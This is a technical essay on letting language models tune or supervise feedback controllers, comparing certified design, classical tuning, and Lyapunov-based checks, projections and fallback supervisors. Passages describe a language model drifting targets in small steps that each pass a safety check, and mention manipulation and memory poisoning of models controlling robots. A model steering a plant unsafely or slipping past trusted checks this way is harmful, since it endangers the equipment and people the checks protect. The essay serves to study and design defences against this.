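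In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025), language models prepare the design problem, and a solver for linear matrix inequalities computes the controller and certifies it. The certificate guarantees a limit on how much the closed loop can amplify disturbances, and it doesn't depend on the language model's reasoning. With one of the weaker models, fixed rules had to replace the model's decisions 35 per cent of the time, but the procedure still succeeded in more than 85 per cent of cases. *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025) aims for a broader proof, using one Lyapunov function to cover a compensator on several different plants.

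Classical methods can tune a controller better than a language model. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) compared classical methods with open language models that a factory can run on its own computers. On a single control loop, the tracking error was 0.106 with a classical method and 0.162 with the language model. On four coupled water tanks, where tuning each loop separately fails, both approaches worked after a numerical optimiser had refined their gains, but the classical one reached a lower value of the cost function, 11.1 instead of 12.0. The classical method still needed someone to choose one design parameter. The language model chose a usable value in eight of ten runs, while taking the median of a few measured response times worked in all ten. Stronger models might do better, but these results give little reason to prefer a language model where a classical method applies.

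### Tuning in operation

Some systems let the language model change parameters while the machine runs. RisConFix, for example, repairs a drone's settings in flight. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns instructions such as "Reverse the car!" into weights and limits for a predictive controller. The language model's prompt lists a range for each parameter. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) describes a similar system for a small-scale race car, in which training rewards the language model for valid parameters. Neither a range in the prompt nor a reward in training guarantees that an untrusted model will choose valid parameters.

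Both systems also let the model change the controller's limits, such as the top speed. Changing a predictive controller's weights provably cannot break its hard limits, but the proof doesn't cover changes to the limits themselves.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. In a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products, a language model sets target purities every five minutes and a predictive controller steers the column towards them. When the column started far from its specification, 95 per cent of runs had an error below 59 with the language model and below 162 with the predictive controller alone. When the column started on specification and the feed changed, the predictive controller did better alone, with 95 per cent of runs below 0.38, compared with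 3.9 with the language model.

Some of the poor results arose because the model began to propose whatever purity the column had drifted to as the new target. This happened in six out of ten runs at one operating point, after the feed flow rose by 20 per cent. In one run, the unwanted component of the bottom product reached 69 per cent, against a specification of 1 per cent.

Rosenthal then added a parameter check. It copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and tests the result against nine limits. If the result violates any limit, the check keeps the last accepted targets. The median error at that operating point fell from 6.4 to 0.49.

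The early steps of the drift still passed because each new target was harmless for 30 minutes by itself, and only the sequence was dangerous. By the time the check intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the check held the column off specification. It also rejected the language model's late attempt to return to specification. A clearer instruction stopped the drift in all ten runs, which is a good repair for a model that follows instructions but does not protect against a compromised one. The copy also matched the column perfectly, which a copy of a real plant would not.

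None of these systems comes with a stability proof for parameters that change in operation.

### The model's error as a disturbance

Du and Chan nevertheless conclude that the fast controller keeps its guarantees. Their summary table lists "inner-loop stability preserved" for language models that set parameters in operation. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. Write the model's answer as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal parameter value and δ is the error.
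2. Assume that large errors are rare, so that for any size ε, the probability that δ is larger than ε is at most some known β(ε).
3. If the command changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameters, the error changes the command by at most L times the size of δ.
4. Treat that change as a disturbance to the ideal loop, and require the ideal loop to be input-to-state stable.

A loop is input-to-state stable if the size of its state never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and shrinks to zero over time, and the second depends only on the largest disturbance and is zero if there is none. A bounded disturbance can therefore push the state only a bounded distance from the target. For example, if the next state is 0.5x + d, where x is the current state and the disturbance d is never larger than 0.1 in size, then after t steps the size of the state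 is at most 0.5ᵗ times its starting size plus 0.2.

If all four steps hold, a bounded error in the parameters leads to a bounded error in the state. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and leave each system's designers to prove the assumptions. They also concede that nobody can yet bound δ in general, because a language model can be confident when it is wrong. The table entry is therefore stronger than its supporting argument.

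### Gain errors grow with the state

The third step fails for the most common parameter, the gain. Suppose a plant's state x grows by 20 per cent per step without control, and the controller subtracts k times the state, so the next state is (1.2 − k)x. With the ideal gain of 0.7, the state halves at every step. If the model's error is −0.6, the gain is 0.1 and the next state is 1.1x. The state then grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps and continues to grow without bound, even though the error is bounded.

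The gain multiplies the state, so an error δ changes the command by δ·x. This disturbance grows with x, so no single L covers every state. A designer could restrict the argument to states of size 10 or less, where L is 10. An error of 0.6 then gives a disturbance of up to 6, and the next state can be as large as 0.5 × 10 + 6 = 11, which is outside the region where L is valid. If errors are at most 0.4, the next state is at most 9, which is inside the region, and the argument holds. The error bound must therefore be small enough for the particular loop, as in Shamma and Athans's lemma on mismatched gains.

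The template suits targets better than gains. If the controller steers the same plant towards a target r, the next state is 0.5x + 0.7r. An error of at most 1 in the target shifts the next state by at most 0.7, however large x is, so the state ends up within 1.4 of where it should be. Rosenthal's language model sets targets, and the column's purities always stay between 0 and 100 per cent. But a bounded state can still be bad, as it was when the bottom product had 69 per cent of the wrong component.

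The language model's slow pace can harm or help stability. If the controller holds the gain of 0.1 for 1,000 steps, the state grows by a factor of more than 10⁴¹, though in practice something would break first. Limiting how fast the gain may change doesn't help, because the gain can still reach a bad value gradually. But if every permitted setting is stable, a long wait between changes acts as a dwell time. A designer can rely on this only if trusted code enforces the wait and someone has calculated how long it must be. Du and Chan describe the arrangement as a switched system and note that its stability across changes made by a language model remains largely unanalysed.

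### Rare errors and chosen errors

Even for targets, the second step assumes too much about an untrusted model. Suppose tests find a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 answers. A model that answers every ten seconds gives 8,640 answers a day, so it would make between eight and nine dangerous errors a day on average. If the errors are independent, fewer than one day in 5,000 would be free of them. The template can then support at best a probabilistic statement, and each error stays in effect for ten seconds.

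The figure of one in 1,000 does not apply if an attacker can write to the event log, because it describes how the model responds to inputs like those in the tests, and the attacker chooses the inputs. Du and Chan cite demonstrations in which people manipulated language models into making robots act unsafely, and others in which people poisoned a model's stored memories. They suggest conformal prediction as a way to obtain a bound, but its guarantee also covers only cases that resemble the calibration data.

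Trusted code can enforce a bound instead of estimating one. In the example, it can clip the gain to between 0.25 and 2.15. Each step then shrinks the state to at most 95 per cent of its previous size, whatever gains the language model proposes and in whatever order. With several gains, however, setting separate limits on each either allows unsafe combinations or excludes many safe ones, as happened with the drone autopilots. Which combinations are safe can also depend on what the machine is doing at the time.

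### Moving a proposal to the nearest safe value

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, use a check that takes the current state into account. Their setter is not a language model but a small attention network, which uses the same basic mechanism. It chooses the gains of a robot arm's controller every 10 milliseconds. The check works with a single Lyapunov function V and a required rate of decrease α. At each state, the admissible set contains the parameters for which

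dV/dt ≤ −αV.

If the setter's proposal is in this set, the controller uses it. Otherwise, the check projects it, replacing it with the nearest parameters in the set.

A 1 kg mass on a frictionless track shows how this works. Its distance from the target is x1, its velocity is x2, and the controller applies the force −k1·x1 − k2·x2. With V = x1² + x1x2 + x2² and α = 0.5, the admissible gains at four states are as follows.

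| Position and velocity | Admissible gains |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | k1 at least 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | k2 at least 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | k1 + k2 at least 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | k1 − k2 at most 0.5 |

If the setter proposes 0.5 for both gains at (1, 1), the check raises both to 0.75, the nearest admissible point. This point is easy to find because the force is a weighted sum of the gains, which makes the condition a single linear inequality. Cirrincione and Fagiolini restrict the adjustable part of their controller so that the same is true for the arm.

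Their theorem states that with this projection V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the arm's tracking error decays exponentially. The projection enforces the inequality at every moment, and the inequality implies the decay. The theorem also assumes that the network responds smoothly and that its inputs change at a limited speed, but the proof for the projected version uses neither assumption. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of proposals from the setter.

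The check has to run at every control step, even if proposals arrive only every ten seconds. At (1, 0), gains of k1 = 0.5 and k2 = 0 are admissible. If the controller held them, the weight would swing forever because nothing damps it. With a check at every step, the force changes as soon as those gains stop being admissible. A digital controller also needs some margin in the inequality to cover the motion between steps.

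### What the projection relies on

The check must use the same Lyapunov function V for every proposed setting. If it used each setting's own Lyapunov function, it would allow the destructive alternation described in the first section.

A check that uses only setting 1's function rejects the alternation at its second step, because setting 2 would raise that function. The check therefore keeps setting 1, and the state goes to zero. With a check at every step, V only has to decrease under at least one available setting at each state, which is much easier to achieve than making it decrease under all of them.

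The admissible set must therefore never be empty. Cirrincione and Fagiolini assume this for every state in the arm's operating range. For the weight on the track, the assumption is true with α = 0.5 but false with α = 1.5, because at (2, −1) V falls at a rate of 1 regardless of the gains. The theorem limits the gains but not the force they produce, so the motor's limits can also leave no admissible gains. If the motor can push with at most 3 newtons, this happens when the weight passes the target at more than 4 metres per second.

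One way to prove that the set is never empty is to find a fixed setting that is always in it. For the weight, as long as the motor can deliver the force, k1 = k2 = 1 gives dV/dt = −V at every state, which is twice the required rate.

The last assumption is that the model is correct, because the check calculates dV/dt from the model instead of measuring it. At (0, 1), the check accepts the gain k2 = 0.75, but V rises if the motor delivers only half the commanded force. An unknown push that never exceeds 0.1 newtons is less serious. V still falls when the weight is far from the target, and the position error eventually stays below half a metre. The input-to-state stability argument works here because the push doesn't grow with the state.

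The robot arm violates the assumption of a correct model, and this is hard to avoid because its friction depends on an internal state that no sensor measures. A check that uses only the measured state therefore cannot calculate dV/dt exactly. Proving the result for the real arm would require a bound on the friction error and enough margin to cover it.

In simulation, the network's gains roughly halved the tracking error compared with fixed gains when the friction's memory lasted one or two seconds. When it lasted five seconds, four of ten training runs diverged or produced a network whose output did not depend on the arm's load. According to the theorem, projection should make the error decay no matter how badly the network has learned, so these failures are a reason to test whether the theorem's assumptions held.

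### Supervisors with a fallback

A supervisor can also reject a bad proposal. Shou and colleagues describe a design by Cui and colleagues in which a learned controller proposes actions and a supervisor accepts only those that satisfy Lyapunov and safety conditions. If an action fails, the supervisor hands control to a predictive controller or another stabilising fallback.

The same rule works for parameters. On the track, the supervisor can use the language model's gains whenever they satisfy dV/dt ≤ −0.5V, and k1 = k2 = 1 otherwise. V then falls at every moment, even if an adversary proposes the gains. The adversary can at most slow the weight down, so that V takes up to 1.4 seconds to halve instead of 0.7.

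Unlike projection, this rule doesn't need the admissible set to have a simple shape. The proposal can be a set of cost weights or a new controller, provided that trusted code can compute the resulting command and its effect on V. If the controller has a memory, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller, V must include that memory. However, the supervisor discards even proposals that narrowly fail. At (1, 1), it replaces gains of 0.7 and 0.7 with gains of 1 and 1, while projection would change them only to 0.75 and 0.75.

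The guarantee depends on the fallback. When Rosenthal's check rejects a proposal, it falls back on the last accepted target, which nobody has proved safe and which the model can shift a little at a time. At the first step there is no accepted target to fall back on, so at one operating point, where the check rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, every run ended at that step. The rejected proposal was the column's normal specification. It lay exactly on one of the nine limits, and the predictive controller overshot that limit by less than 0.0005. The same lack of margin between target and limit caused 534 of the check's 590 interventions.

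The fallback only needs a proof inside the region where V is at most its starting value, because V never rises under the supervisor and the machine therefore can't leave that region. For example, the gains k1 = k2 = 1 never require more than the motor's limit of 3 newtons as long as V is at most 6.75. A weight that starts at rest up to 2.5 metres from the target meets this condition, so the supervisor can accept proposals from any language model and still bring the weight to the target.
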